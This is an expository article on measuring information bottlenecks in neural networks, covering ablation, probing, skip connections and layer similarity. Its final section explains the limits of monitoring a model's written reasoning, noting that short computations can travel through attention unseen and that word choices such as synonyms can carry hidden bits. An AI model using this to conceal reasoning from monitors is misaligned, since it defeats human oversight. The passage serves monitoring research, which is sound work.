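One 14-layer deletion in Qwen2.5-7B provides some evidence that deleting layers does more than remove information. It left the model with a perplexity of 176,657, whereas a model with no information that spread its guesses evenly over the vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 152,000. The remaining layers were producing confident wrong answers from activations they had not learned to handle. After 500 steps of training a small set of added weights, the perplexity was 45.

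The damage before retraining was also a poor guide to how much could be recovered. Usama and Jung compared two ways of choosing which layer to keep from each group of similar layers. Keeping the most typical layer gave a perplexity of 288 before retraining and 35 after. Keeping the layer that changed its input most gave a much worse perplexity before retraining, 2,280, but a better one after, 27.

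Milder interventions reduce the problem. Schulz and colleagues add noise with the same mean and variance as the real activations, though partial mixing can still change the variance, and the noise ignores correlations between units. Resampling keeps each component's values realistic, and resampling a whole layer at once keeps its units consistent with one another. Trying several replacements also helps. If zero, mean and resampled ablation all destroy performance on a task, the result is unlikely to be due to one odd replacement value.

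The most thorough remedy is to retrain the network with the information missing. Schulz and colleagues mention retraining as an established but compute-intensive way to avoid unfamiliar inputs when masking images. However, a retrained network may learn to solve the task using other information. If its performance recovers, the task didn't require the missing information, but the original network may still have depended on it.

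## One small network measured in each way

A network small enough to check by hand can get very different results from these methods. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which are independent and each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The 16 possible inputs are equally likely, so the input has 4 bits of entropy. The target is $a$. One hidden unit computes

$$t = a + 0.1b,$$

and the output is the sign of $t$: 1 if $t$ is positive and −1 otherwise.

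| $a$ | $b$ | $t$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.9 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 | −1 |

Each row covers four inputs, because $c$ and $d$ don't affect $t$. The output is always correct. Every path from input to output passes through $t$, so this unit is a cut and a built-in bottleneck.

### How many bits the unit carries

The four values of $t$ are equally likely, so $I(X;T)$ is exactly 2 bits, one for $a$ and one for $b$. For someone who already knows $a$, 1 bit of uncertainty about $t$ remains. The task-relevant information is the difference,

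$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T\mid Y) = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Binning can give other answers.

| Bins | Estimated $I(X;T)$ | Estimated $I(T;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| narrower than 0.2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| width 2, with an edge at 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| width 2, with edges at −1 and 1 | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| one bin from −2 to 2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The second row looks like a perfect bottleneck that keeps only the answer. Shifting the same bins by 1 gives the third row, where 0.9 and −0.9 share a bin. The estimate is now only half a bit about the answer for the unit, but a full bit for the output. The data processing inequality rules this out for true mutual information, but estimates need not obey it, as Geiger (2020) points out in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*.

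Geiger also notes that widening the bins has the same effect as shrinking the activations. If the unit's output were $10t$, its values would be ±9 and ±11, and the bins in the second row would give 2 bits, although each value would keep its sign. Adding Gaussian noise to $t$ instead of binning it gives almost exactly 2 bits at a standard deviation of 0.01 and about 1.5 bits at 0.1.

Tighter clusters don't necessarily mean less information either, since $t = a + 0.001b$ would still carry 2 bits. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, show the reverse with a toy model in which strong noise lowers the mutual information without drawing the points in each class closer together. In around 500 trained networks, they found a nonlinear relationship between geometric and information compression, which changed direction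 under some training settings.

Unlike a bin, the sign function at the output is part of the network. It permanently removes $b$, leaving exactly 1 bit. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks with hidden units of this kind. In one that classified handwritten digits, a layer ended up with slightly more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, which suggests that it had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit. Even in these networks, the count is reliable only for narrow layers. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 images are enough for about ten binary units. Most of the networks compressed late in training, but compression did not consistently go with better performance on new data.

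### Reading $b$ from the unit

A probe for $a$ is easy, since a threshold at 0 is always right. A probe for $b$ is harder because the values of $b$, in ascending order of $t$, are −1, 1, −1 and 1, and no single threshold separates them.

| Decoder for $b$ | Accuracy | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| standard linear probe | 50% | 0.007 bits |
| best single threshold | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| nonlinear probe | 100% | 1 bit |

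A threshold at $t=1$ predicts $b$ correctly in three of the four cases, failing only at $t=-0.9$. The usual linear probe, which Alain and Bengio trained by minimising cross-entropy, does no better than guessing. Reversing the sign of $t$ also reverses $b$, so the fitted probe puts its threshold at 0. A nonlinear probe can compute $10\,(t - \operatorname{sign} t)$, which equals $b$ exactly.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends asking separately whether information is present, whether a linear decoder can extract it, and how complex a decoder it requires. Information about $b$ is present, but a linear decoder can extract hardly any of it, and extracting it requires a decoder with two more thresholds than a linear probe has.

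The network doesn't use $b$, even though a probe can recover it. Changing $b$ moves $t$ by 0.2, while $t$ is always at least 0.9 from zero, so the output stays the same.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar gap in small transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. In the harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of how deeply each position was nested had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the directions that the probe had found did not reduce accuracy in those versions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random connection. Unlike $b$, however, the depth directions may still be used, because further interventions suggested that they help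 determine where the model attends.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) offers a way to look for cases where a probe reads information that the model doesn't use. It divides the features a probe relies on into those that the model also uses and those that only the probe uses. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. In the small network, subtracting $0.1b$ from $t$ would likewise make the nonlinear probe fail while leaving every output correct.

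### Removing the unit

The mean of $t$ is 0, so zero-ablation and mean-ablation are the same. With $t$ fixed at 0, the output is −1 for every input, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Resampling $t$ from a random input also gives 50% accuracy, because the sign of the replacement is unrelated to the current $a$. These drops show that the unit is necessary, as any complete cut is.

Weakening the unit by multiplying $t$ by 0.01 leaves accuracy at 100%. Accuracy drops only when the multiplier reaches zero, a step that testing several multipliers would reveal but a single ablation doesn't. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a deletion is one point on a scale of possible interventions, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change in its input.

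### Adding a skip connection

Now let the network keep all four inputs in a stream, $(a,b,c,d)$, and let the unit add its result to the first entry. The stream becomes

$$(a+t,\ b,\ c,\ d) = (2a+0.1b,\ b,\ c,\ d),$$

and the output is the sign of the first entry. That entry takes the values ±1.9 and ±2.1, so accuracy is still 100%.

The unit computes the same $t$ as before, so its information estimates and probe results are unchanged. But $t$ is no longer a cut, because $a$ can also reach the output through the skip connection. The complete stream is a cut, and it carries all 4 bits because $b$, $c$ and $d$ have their own entries, and subtracting $0.1b$ from the first entry gives $2a$. A linear probe on the stream recovers $b$ perfectly.

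Fixing $t$ at 0 now leaves the first entry as $a$, and accuracy stays at 100%. Removing the skip connection's copy of $a$ instead leaves $t$, and accuracy is again 100%. Removing both reduces accuracy to 50%. Either route is therefore sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. When $t$ is fixed, the skip connection compensates without changing its behaviour. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensation in language models likewise comes from a capacity that was already there.

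One way to find such a backup is to measure each component's effect twice, with the main component present and with it removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranks components by how much their effect grows when the main component is removed. Removing the skip connection's copy of $a$ does not reduce performance while $t$ is present, but reduces it by 50 percentage points once $t$ is gone. Removing $c$ does not reduce performance in either case, so the comparison distinguishes a backup from an irrelevant input.

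They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using sentences where the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with the other name mentioned earlier. Removing the three attention heads that normally supply the name changed the correct name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Given a backup head and another head chosen at random, their score ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the score depended on which heads were missing.

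### When the choice of replacement changes the result

With the skip connection in place, resampling no longer agrees with mean-ablation. Suppose the replacement comes from an input with values $a'$ and $b'$. The first entry is then

$$a + a' + 0.1b'.$$

If $a'$ equals $a$, which happens half the time, the output is correct. If not, the first two terms cancel and the output is the sign of $b'$, which is right half the time. Accuracy is therefore 75%, compared with 100% under mean-ablation. Resampling replaces $t$'s contribution from this input with one from another input, which can cancel the skip connection's copy of $a$.

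It also gives $b$ an influence it never has in normal operation. When $b'=1$, the output is 1 if either route indicates 1. When $b'=-1$, the output is 1 only if both do. If either part is enough, patching one part reveals its influence in only one direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that the direction reverses when both parts are needed. In this network, the value of $b$ therefore determines which direction works.

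Zero-ablation and mean-ablation would also give different results if the unit's output were $t+2$ and the next step subtracted the 2. Replacing the unit's output with its mean would leave accuracy at 100%, but replacing it with 0 would make the network's output −1 for every input, reducing accuracy to 50%.

### Counting the dimensions of the stream

Chun and colleagues show that computing the participation ratio doesn't require the eigenvalues, so we can do it by hand. The ratio is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries in the covariance matrix. Before the block, the four entries of the stream each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the ratio is $4^2/4 = 4$.

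After the block, the first entry is $2a+0.1b$. Its variance is $4+0.01=4.01$, and its covariance with $b$ is 0.1, which appears twice in the matrix. The ratio is

$$\frac{(4.01+1+1+1)^2}{4.01^2+2(0.1)^2+1+1+1} = \frac{49.14}{19.10} \approx 2.57.$$

Now multiply the first entry by 10, making it $20a+b$. Its variance is 401 and its covariance with $b$ is 1:

$$\frac{(401+1+1+1)^2}{401^2+2(1)^2+1+1+1} = \frac{163{,}216}{160{,}806} \approx 1.01.$$

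The output is the same, and the stream still has rank 4 and carries 4 bits. The ratio has fallen only because nearly all the variance is now in one entry.

Dividing each entry by its standard deviation brings the ratio back to 3.995, with or without the multiplication. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) uses this correction for similarity scores in language models, which a few large dimensions can dominate. With this correction, however, an entry containing only faint noise would count as much as any other.

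Real models are usually less extreme than the rescaled stream, where the first entry holds 99% of the variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, after centring, the largest single dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, with a range of 1% to 17% across models. Even a 9% share limits the participation ratio to at most $1/0.09^2 \approx 123$, however many thousands of dimensions the stream has.

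The largest direction in this example happens to determine the output. Multiplying $c$ by 10 instead would give a participation ratio of 1.12, with most of the variance in an entry that the output ignores. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network where variance was a poor guide to importance. The network was trained to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and it learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

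### The results side by side

Each row of the table answers a different question, so the results don't contradict one another.

| Measure | Without the skip connection | With the skip connection | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact $I(X;T)$ | 2 bits in $t$ | 2 bits in $t$, 4 in the stream | How much about the input do the exact activations determine? |
| $I(X;T)$ with bins of width 2 and an edge at 0 | 1 bit in $t$ | 1 bit in $t$, 4 in the stream | How much remains at this resolution? |
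| exact $I(T;Y)$ | 1 bit in $t$ | 1 bit in $t$, 1 in the stream | Is the answer present? |
| probes for $b$ on $t$ | 75% with one threshold, 100% nonlinear | the same | Can this kind of decoder recover $b$? |
| changing $b$ in the input | output never changes | output never changes | Does the answer depend on $b$? |
| fixing $t$ at its mean | accuracy 50% | accuracy 100% | Does the network need this unit? |
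| resampling $t$ | accuracy 50% | accuracy 75% | What happens if the unit carries another input's value? |
| participation ratio | from 4 at the input to 1 in $t$ | from 4 to 2.57 in the stream, or 1.01 after rescaling | How evenly is the variance spread? |

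## How architecture creates, hides and moves bottlenecks

In the small network, a single skip connection stopped a unit from being a bottleneck without changing the unit's activations. Other design choices also redirect information, and some make a network look as if it has learned to compress information, regardless of what it has learned.

### Skip connections around thin blocks

Some image classifiers contain blocks that are narrow in the middle by design. An early block in ResNet-50 takes in 256 channels (a channel holds one feature at every position in the image), reduces them to 64, processes those and expands the result to 256 again. It then adds this result to the 256 channels it received. Because the input bypasses the 64 channels, they are a bottleneck only for what the block adds.

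In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from two trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, a plain VGG-style chain of 15 layers and a residual network with 54 blocks. Each layer of the chain had 128 channels so that any one could be removed. Deleting any layer of the chain reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting a residual block made no noticeable difference unless the block shrank the image, in which case the effect was modest.

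These results are weak evidence of how much information each layer carries. Removing a layer from the chain feeds the previous layer's output straight into the next layer. By the data processing inequality, that output contains at least as much information about the image as the removed layer's output would have, but in a format the next layer has never received. In the residual network, the next block still gets everything that earlier blocks wrote, in roughly the usual format.

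Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. Three residual blocks compute

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\bigl(y_0+f_1(y_0)\bigr) + f_3\bigl(y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2(y_0+f_1(y_0))\bigr).$$

A signal can enter or skip each block, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks left $2^{44}$ paths and an error rate of around 20%. One explanation is that the network acts like an ensemble, a group of networks that vote. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) offers another, in which successive blocks refine a single estimate and leaving one out makes the estimate slightly rougher. The path count can't show which explanation is right, because $f_2$ acts on the sum $y_0+f_1(y_0)$, and unless $f_2$ is linear, its output doesn't divide into one contribution per path. Under either explanation, no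 single block is a cut, because the signal can skip it.

A real cut consists of every connection crossed by a line that separates the input from the output on the network's diagram. A line through the thin part of the ResNet-50 block crosses the 64 channels and also the 256 that bypass them. In a transformer, a line through the hidden units of an MLP also crosses the residual stream at every token position. To test whether a proposed cut misses a connection, one can hold all the activations in the cut at their values from one input, then change the input. If the output changes, some path bypasses the proposed cut.

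### Removing layers from language models

Language models can also work with some layers removed, but how much performance they keep depends on the task. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and retrained the pruned model on answers generated by the intact one. The pruned model kept about 90% of the original performance on classification benchmarks, where a model only scores a fixed set of answers. It kept 63% on tasks that require writing out a solution or a summary.

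More suitable training data didn't close the gap. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the intact Llama scored 79.3% and the pruned one 0.9%. Retraining all the remaining weights on solutions to similar problems raised the pruned model's score to 51.5% at best. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% after pruning and recovered to 65.2% with retraining.

Shrestha and colleagues then removed one layer at a time. This usually did little harm to summarisation, but removing particular layers sharply lowered mathematics and coding scores. To check whether the models had only lost the ability to write coherently, they asked for just the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Accuracy still fell when they removed layers near the middle of Llama, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic. Removing layer 23 of Qwen made unbalanced brackets much more common in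 its code.

Other models show the same selectivity. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing layers such as 6, 23 and 35 from Qwen3-8B sharply lowers its GSM8K score, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even a few layers can make long chains of reasoning collapse while scores on knowledge tests stay stable. A layer that seems dispensable on a multiple-choice test may therefore be a functional bottleneck for arithmetic, and detecting this requires testing the layer's removal on several tasks.

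The position of the dispensable layers also varies between models. Studies of language models often find them in the middle and later parts of the network. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) found a broad dispensable region near the start and a narrower one near the end in VGGT, a family of models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images.

### Why layers in a residual stream look alike

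Researchers also look for idle layers by comparing the activations of different layers. A common similarity score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It is 1 when two layers arrange the same inputs identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. A high score between neighbouring layers can suggest that the later one does nothing.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) shows that adding each layer's update to the stream is enough to produce high CKA scores between successive layers. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to all the earlier ones. The stream after layer 21 is then the sum of 21 updates, 20 of which were already in the stream after layer 20. The CKA between the two is 20/21, or about 0.95, even though layer 21's update is entirely new.

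They summarise all the similarities in a model with $L$ layers as an effective depth. Their formula simplifies to

$$D_\text{eff} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(i,j)},$$

which is 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. The result is $L$ if the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For the idealised stream it is $2L/(L+1)$, which is below 2 however many layers there are. The models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 layers. Someone unaware of the idealised value could conclude that they waste nearly all of their depth.

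Fifteen of the sixteen models scored 20 to 44% below the idealised value. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to correlations between the layers' updates. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, also scored below the idealised value after they corrected for very large activations at the first token. They warn against using the score to choose which layers to remove.

Usama and Jung counted pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 in 13 language models. They found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many such pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones, and concluded that redundancy is mostly not between neighbours. But a model with 28 layers has only 27 adjacent pairs and 351 non-adjacent ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the 27 adjacent pairs passed the threshold, compared with 125 of the 351 others, so neighbours were far more likely to be similar. In the same idealised baseline with 28 layers,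 46 non-adjacent pairs would pass even though no update repeats another.

The position of the normalisation step affects how much a skip connection carries. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compare two arrangements:

$$\text{Pre-LN: } x_{l+1}=x_l+F(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)), \qquad \text{Post-LN: } x_{l+1}=\mathrm{LN}(x_l+F(x_l)).$$

LN rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current language models use Pre-LN, which leaves the skip path untouched, whereas Post-LN rescales the skip path's contents at every step. If each update is orthogonal to the stream and equally large, every Post-LN step shrinks the earlier contents by a factor of $\sqrt2$, leaving them at about a thousandth of their original size after 20 steps. Under Pre-LN, the earlier contents keep their size while the stream grows. After 20 such orthogonal updates, each as large as the original vector, that vector's length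 would still be 22% of the stream's.

Chen and Wei derive the same factor of $\sqrt2$ for the training signal flowing backwards, and prevent the decay by multiplying the skip path by the number of sublayers before the addition. Training can also reduce the decay by making the updates smaller. A skip connection on a diagram therefore shows that information can bypass a block, but not how much does. Researchers can measure this by patching only the part of the stream that bypassed the block and seeing how much the output changes.

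### Thin convolutions and parallel branches

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has thin layers and no residual skip connections. Most of it consists of modules in which several branches process the same input and the module concatenates their outputs. The input to the module mixed3a has 192 channels. One branch reduces these to 16 with a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately, and then produces 32 channels with a 5×5 convolution, which also combines values from neighbouring positions.

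It is tempting to inspect the 16 channels one by one, but they may mean little individually. Call the weights of the thin layer $A$ and those of the 5×5 convolution $B$. If nothing came between the two layers, the branch would compute $BA$, and

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

for any invertible 16 × 16 matrix $M$. The network could therefore mix the 16 channels in any reversible way without changing its output. For this reason, researchers who map the features of InceptionV1 generally treat the two layers as a low-rank factorisation of one layer and look at the product of their weights.

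The product is an approximation because a ReLU sits between the two layers. If a thin unit's values for four image patches are −2, −1, 1 and 2 before the ReLU, they become 0, 0, 1 and 2 after it. The multiplied weights therefore predict a difference between the first two patches that the 5×5 convolution can't detect. Comparing the predicted outputs with recorded ones shows how much this matters in a particular branch.

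Information can also bypass the 16 channels, because the other branches read the same 192 input channels. A cut through the narrowest part of every branch crosses 64 + 96 + 16 + 32 = 208 channels, which is more than entered the module. In mixed4a, the first module of the next group, the same count is 368 for an input of 480, which is narrower than the input but still far more than 16. Creating a severe bottleneck in InceptionV1 requires narrowing a whole layer and retraining the network.

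A branch could still be the only route for one kind of feature. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) looked for such specialisation in layers mixed4a to mixed4e. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features (here 32) from a long list. Bozoukov trained one on each whole layer and measured how much of each feature's direction lay in each branch. Features for animals and their body parts were concentrated in the 5×5 branches, and colour features in a 1×1 branch.

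The concentration in mixed4d was only partial, since the 5×5 branch held about 40 to 60% of each animal-part feature and the other branches held the rest. The branch supplies 64 of the layer's 528 channels, so it would hold about 12% of a random direction's squared length, or 35% of its length. Bozoukov reports a share of the "total norm", which normally means length, and by that measure 40% would be only slightly more than chance. The features are also selected examples. The branch's share of a feature describes only where the feature is stored, and removing the whole branch would show whether the network needs it to recognise animals.

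### When the image is too small for the network

Late layers can also look compressed because they have nothing left to do. A unit in a convolutional layer responds only to a limited square of the image, its receptive field, whose width grows with depth:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i.$$

Here $r_0=1$, $k_l$ is the width of layer $l$'s filters, and $s_i$ is how many positions layer $i$'s filters move at each step. *Size Matters* (Richter, Byttner and colleagues, 2021) has $k_l-2$, but only $k_l-1$ agrees with the paper's statement that the first layer's receptive field is as wide as its filter.

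The first seven convolutional layers of VGG16 have receptive fields of 3, 5, 10, 14, 24, 32 and 40 pixels. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so units in layer 7 can cover the whole image. Richter and colleagues call layer 8 the border layer because it is the first to receive input from a layer whose receptive field is larger than the image. In their plain networks, probe accuracy stopped improving substantially around the border layer.

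The layers beyond it also use fewer dimensions. *Feature Space Saturation during Training* (Richter, Shenk and colleagues, 2020) defines a layer's saturation as the number of directions needed to hold a chosen share of its variance, usually 99%, divided by the layer's width. The paper calls a run of at least three layers a tail if its average saturation is at least 50% below that of the other layers. VGG16 has a tail from layer 8 onwards.

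The low saturation comes partly from counting each position in a layer's output as a separate data point. In early layers, different positions describe different parts of the image, which creates variation. Beyond the border layer, more and more positions describe the whole image, so they become alike and the variance falls into fewer directions. This can happen without the layer discarding any information about the image's class.

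This may explain part of the tunnel effect. The tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues found in VGG-19 began after layer 7, and the formula also puts that network's border at layer 8. The receptive field can't be the whole explanation, because training on more classes shortened the tunnel while the images stayed the same size.

Changing the image size separates the two explanations. Richter and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to different widths, which adds no detail.

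| Width of the enlarged image | Accuracy | Layers that improved the probes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (original) | 84.64% | mainly the first two thirds |
| 224 pixels | 92.79% | spread most evenly |
| 1,024 pixels | 86.77% | mainly the second half |

They also placed the original images on a black canvas 160 pixels wide. The network behaved much as it did with the 32-pixel images, so its behavior depends on the size of the object, not the size of the canvas.

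Another test is to remove the tail and retrain the network. In VGG19, this cut parameters from 20.2 million to 2.4 million and raised accuracy from 86.63% to 89.35%, so the task didn't need those layers. Skip connections can make otherwise idle layers useful by carrying information from smaller receptive fields past the border layer. In ResNet18, probe accuracy kept improving past that layer. When the skip connections were removed, ResNet18 developed an ordinary tail and its accuracy fell from 84.61% to 79.05%.

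But depth can also destroy information. Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2020), in *Conflicting Bundles*, looked for layers whose outputs become indistinguishable for inputs with different labels. They treat two activations as equal if their difference is too small for the computer to register when it updates the weights. With their learning rate and batch size, the threshold is about 0.0006. Like binning, their criterion depends on a resolution, but this resolution comes from the arithmetic of training.

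If all the inputs collide in this way, the gradient no longer depends on which label belongs to which input. Peer and colleagues set the weights of a tiny network so that all its inputs collided. The network learned to give one class a probability of 0.66 for every input, because that class made up 66% of the data. In an idle tail, by contrast, probes can still separate the classes. Researchers can tell the two cases apart, even at the start of training, by running a sample of training images through each layer and looking for collisions between classes.

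### The output layer of a language model

A language model's output layer multiplies the final vector $h$, which has $D$ numbers, by a table $W$ to get one logit for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. $V$ is usually much larger than $D$. Stacking the logits for many contexts gives a table

$$L = HW^\top,$$

whose rank is at most $D$. In 2018, Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck and argued that it prevents models from matching the true probabilities of the next token.

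Four tokens and two dimensions are enough to show the limit. Give tokens A, B, C and D the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Whatever $h$ is, the logits of A and C add up to zero, and so do those of B and D. The probabilities must then satisfy

$$p_A\,p_C = p_B\,p_D.$$

The model can make any one token nearly certain, but it can't give A and C 49% each and the other two 1% each.

Despite the name, the output layer needn't lose any information. If the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, the logits determine $h$ exactly. The narrow point is $h$, which the output layer expands. This limit can mislead anyone who counts dimensions in the logits. Finding 4,096 of them in a model that is 4,096 wide doesn't show any effect of training, since an untrained copy has the same limit.

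Recent work suggests that the limit on what models can express is mild. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. Basri and Jacobs (2026), cited both in that paper and by Fedzechkina and colleagues, extend this result to the top few tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested real text by fitting the best possible table of rank 2,560, the width of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, to observed next-token frequencies. The table matched those frequencies much more closely than even the largest trained model did. The test covered only a sample of contexts, but the rank limit can't explain the models' errors on that sample.

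Godey and Artzi argue that the greater harm occurs during training. The error signal starts with one number per token in the vocabulary, but passing back through $W$ reduces it to $D$ numbers for the rest of the model. Across five families of language models, this step removed 95 to 99% of the signal's length. That is similar to the loss from a random projection, which would be about 98% for a model 4,096 wide with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A well-chosen projection could keep much more, since relatively few directions hold 50 to 70% of the signal.

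To test the effect on learning, they trained eight models with the same transformer layers but different limits on the rank of the output layer. The rank-4,096 model needed only a sixteenth of the training data to match the final loss of the rank-32 model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal, because a rank of 32 also restricts what a model can express.

Their other experiment avoids that problem. The task is to repeat a single token over and over, which a transformer can do with a vocabulary of any size. The task became harder for a model of width 576 to learn as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, and at the largest size no learning rate they tried worked properly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the softmax bottleneck as two problems, one of expression and one of training.

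### Latent attention caches

In an attention block, each earlier position supplies a key, which determines how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the content it passes on. A model stores these in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, makes the cache smaller by compressing what each position supplies. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) writes it as

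$$c_j = W^{DKV}h_j,\qquad k_j=W^{UK}c_j,\qquad v_j=W^{UV}c_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the attention block's input at position $j$. The model caches only $c_j$ and computes the keys and values for all its attention heads from that.

*NVFP4-MLA* (2026) gives the standard size of $c_j$ as 512 numbers, alongside a separate key of 64 numbers that encodes the token's position. The positional key affects only how much attention a token gets, so all the content passes through $c_j$. DeepSeek-V3 has a stream of 7,168 dimensions and 128 heads, and each head has a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. Caching all of these keys and values would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 576 for the compressed version.

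This is a built-in bottleneck between positions. $W^{DKV}$ maps at least 6,656 of the 7,168 input dimensions to zero, so a difference between two inputs that lies entirely within those dimensions can't change the values that the position passes on in that layer. It can still change how much attention the position gets, through the separate positional key. The shape of the weights also limits the 16,384 key numbers to at most 512 dimensions, even in an untrained copy, so someone who counted those dimensions could mistake the limit for learned compression. Only a count well below 512 could be a finding about training.

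The compressed vector $c_j$ limits what later positions can read from a token at one layer, but it doesn't limit the whole model to the same extent. The token's own stream keeps its full width, and each layer makes a new $c_j$ that can select different information. Over the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3, the cache holds $61\times576=35{,}136$ numbers for each token, about five times the width of the stream. To cut off everything that later positions can learn from a token, a researcher would have to block its cache at every layer, as well as any text that depends on the token.

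Some newer designs instead compress along the length of the text. *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention* (2026) explains that compressed sparse attention merges the states of several tokens into one. Patching the cache entry for one word in such a model may therefore also change what the model stores about the neighbouring words.

### Sampled text as a channel

When a language model writes, its last layer produces the logits, a sampler picks one token, and that token enters the first layer at the next position. In a standard transformer, the token is the only path from the last layer back to the first. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows at most

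$$\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits}$$

per token, while the stream that produced it has thousands of numbers. The average is lower because text is partly predictable. At a perplexity of 6.67, like that of Qwen2.5-7B, it is about 2.7 bits.

The limit applies to each sample. In the experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues, a yes-or-no answer contained a single bit, but they point out that someone who can ask the same question repeatedly can estimate the probabilities behind the answer. About 2,500 samples would give an estimate of a probability near one half with a standard error of one percentage point. The model's internal state can affect that probability in ways that a single answer doesn't reveal.

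Attention also carries information between positions, without passing it through the token. At every layer, a new position can read keys and values that the model computed from earlier positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, these total 65,536 numbers per token across all layers. But attention never carries information back to an earlier layer, so later positions can read what layer 10 writes only from layer 11 onwards, and what the last layer writes can reach them only through the choice of token.

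Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how much later positions depend on each layer in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the first part of a text and measured the effect on the rest. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had little effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the top. But those second-half layers did matter for predicting the next token at the current position. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute results for later use.

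The experiment kept the text fixed, so it measured only effects carried by attention, not those carried by the sampled token. Late layers have fewer layers above them that could use their output, which by itself would reduce their effect. During real generation, skipping a late layer could change the sampled token, which could change all the text after it.

These two routes determine what someone can learn by monitoring a model's written reasoning. A computation that doesn't pass through a token can use each layer at most once, so an 80-layer model can chain at most 80 layers of processing this way. A longer computation has to put some intermediate result into the text. A monitor could therefore catch long calculations and elaborate plans, though the intermediate result may not be readable, since a choice between two synonyms can also carry a bit of information. Shorter computations need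 not appear in the text, because attention can carry their results forward while the model writes about something else.

Editing a model's written reasoning can test whether the model relies on it. Suppose a model writes "17 × 3 = 51" on the way to an answer. A researcher can change 51 to 52, keep the cached activations for earlier positions, and let the model continue. If the final answer changes to match, the model relied on the written number. If it doesn't, the model either got the result through attention or calculated it again. Relying on the text to monitor that step is supported only if the answer changes to match.

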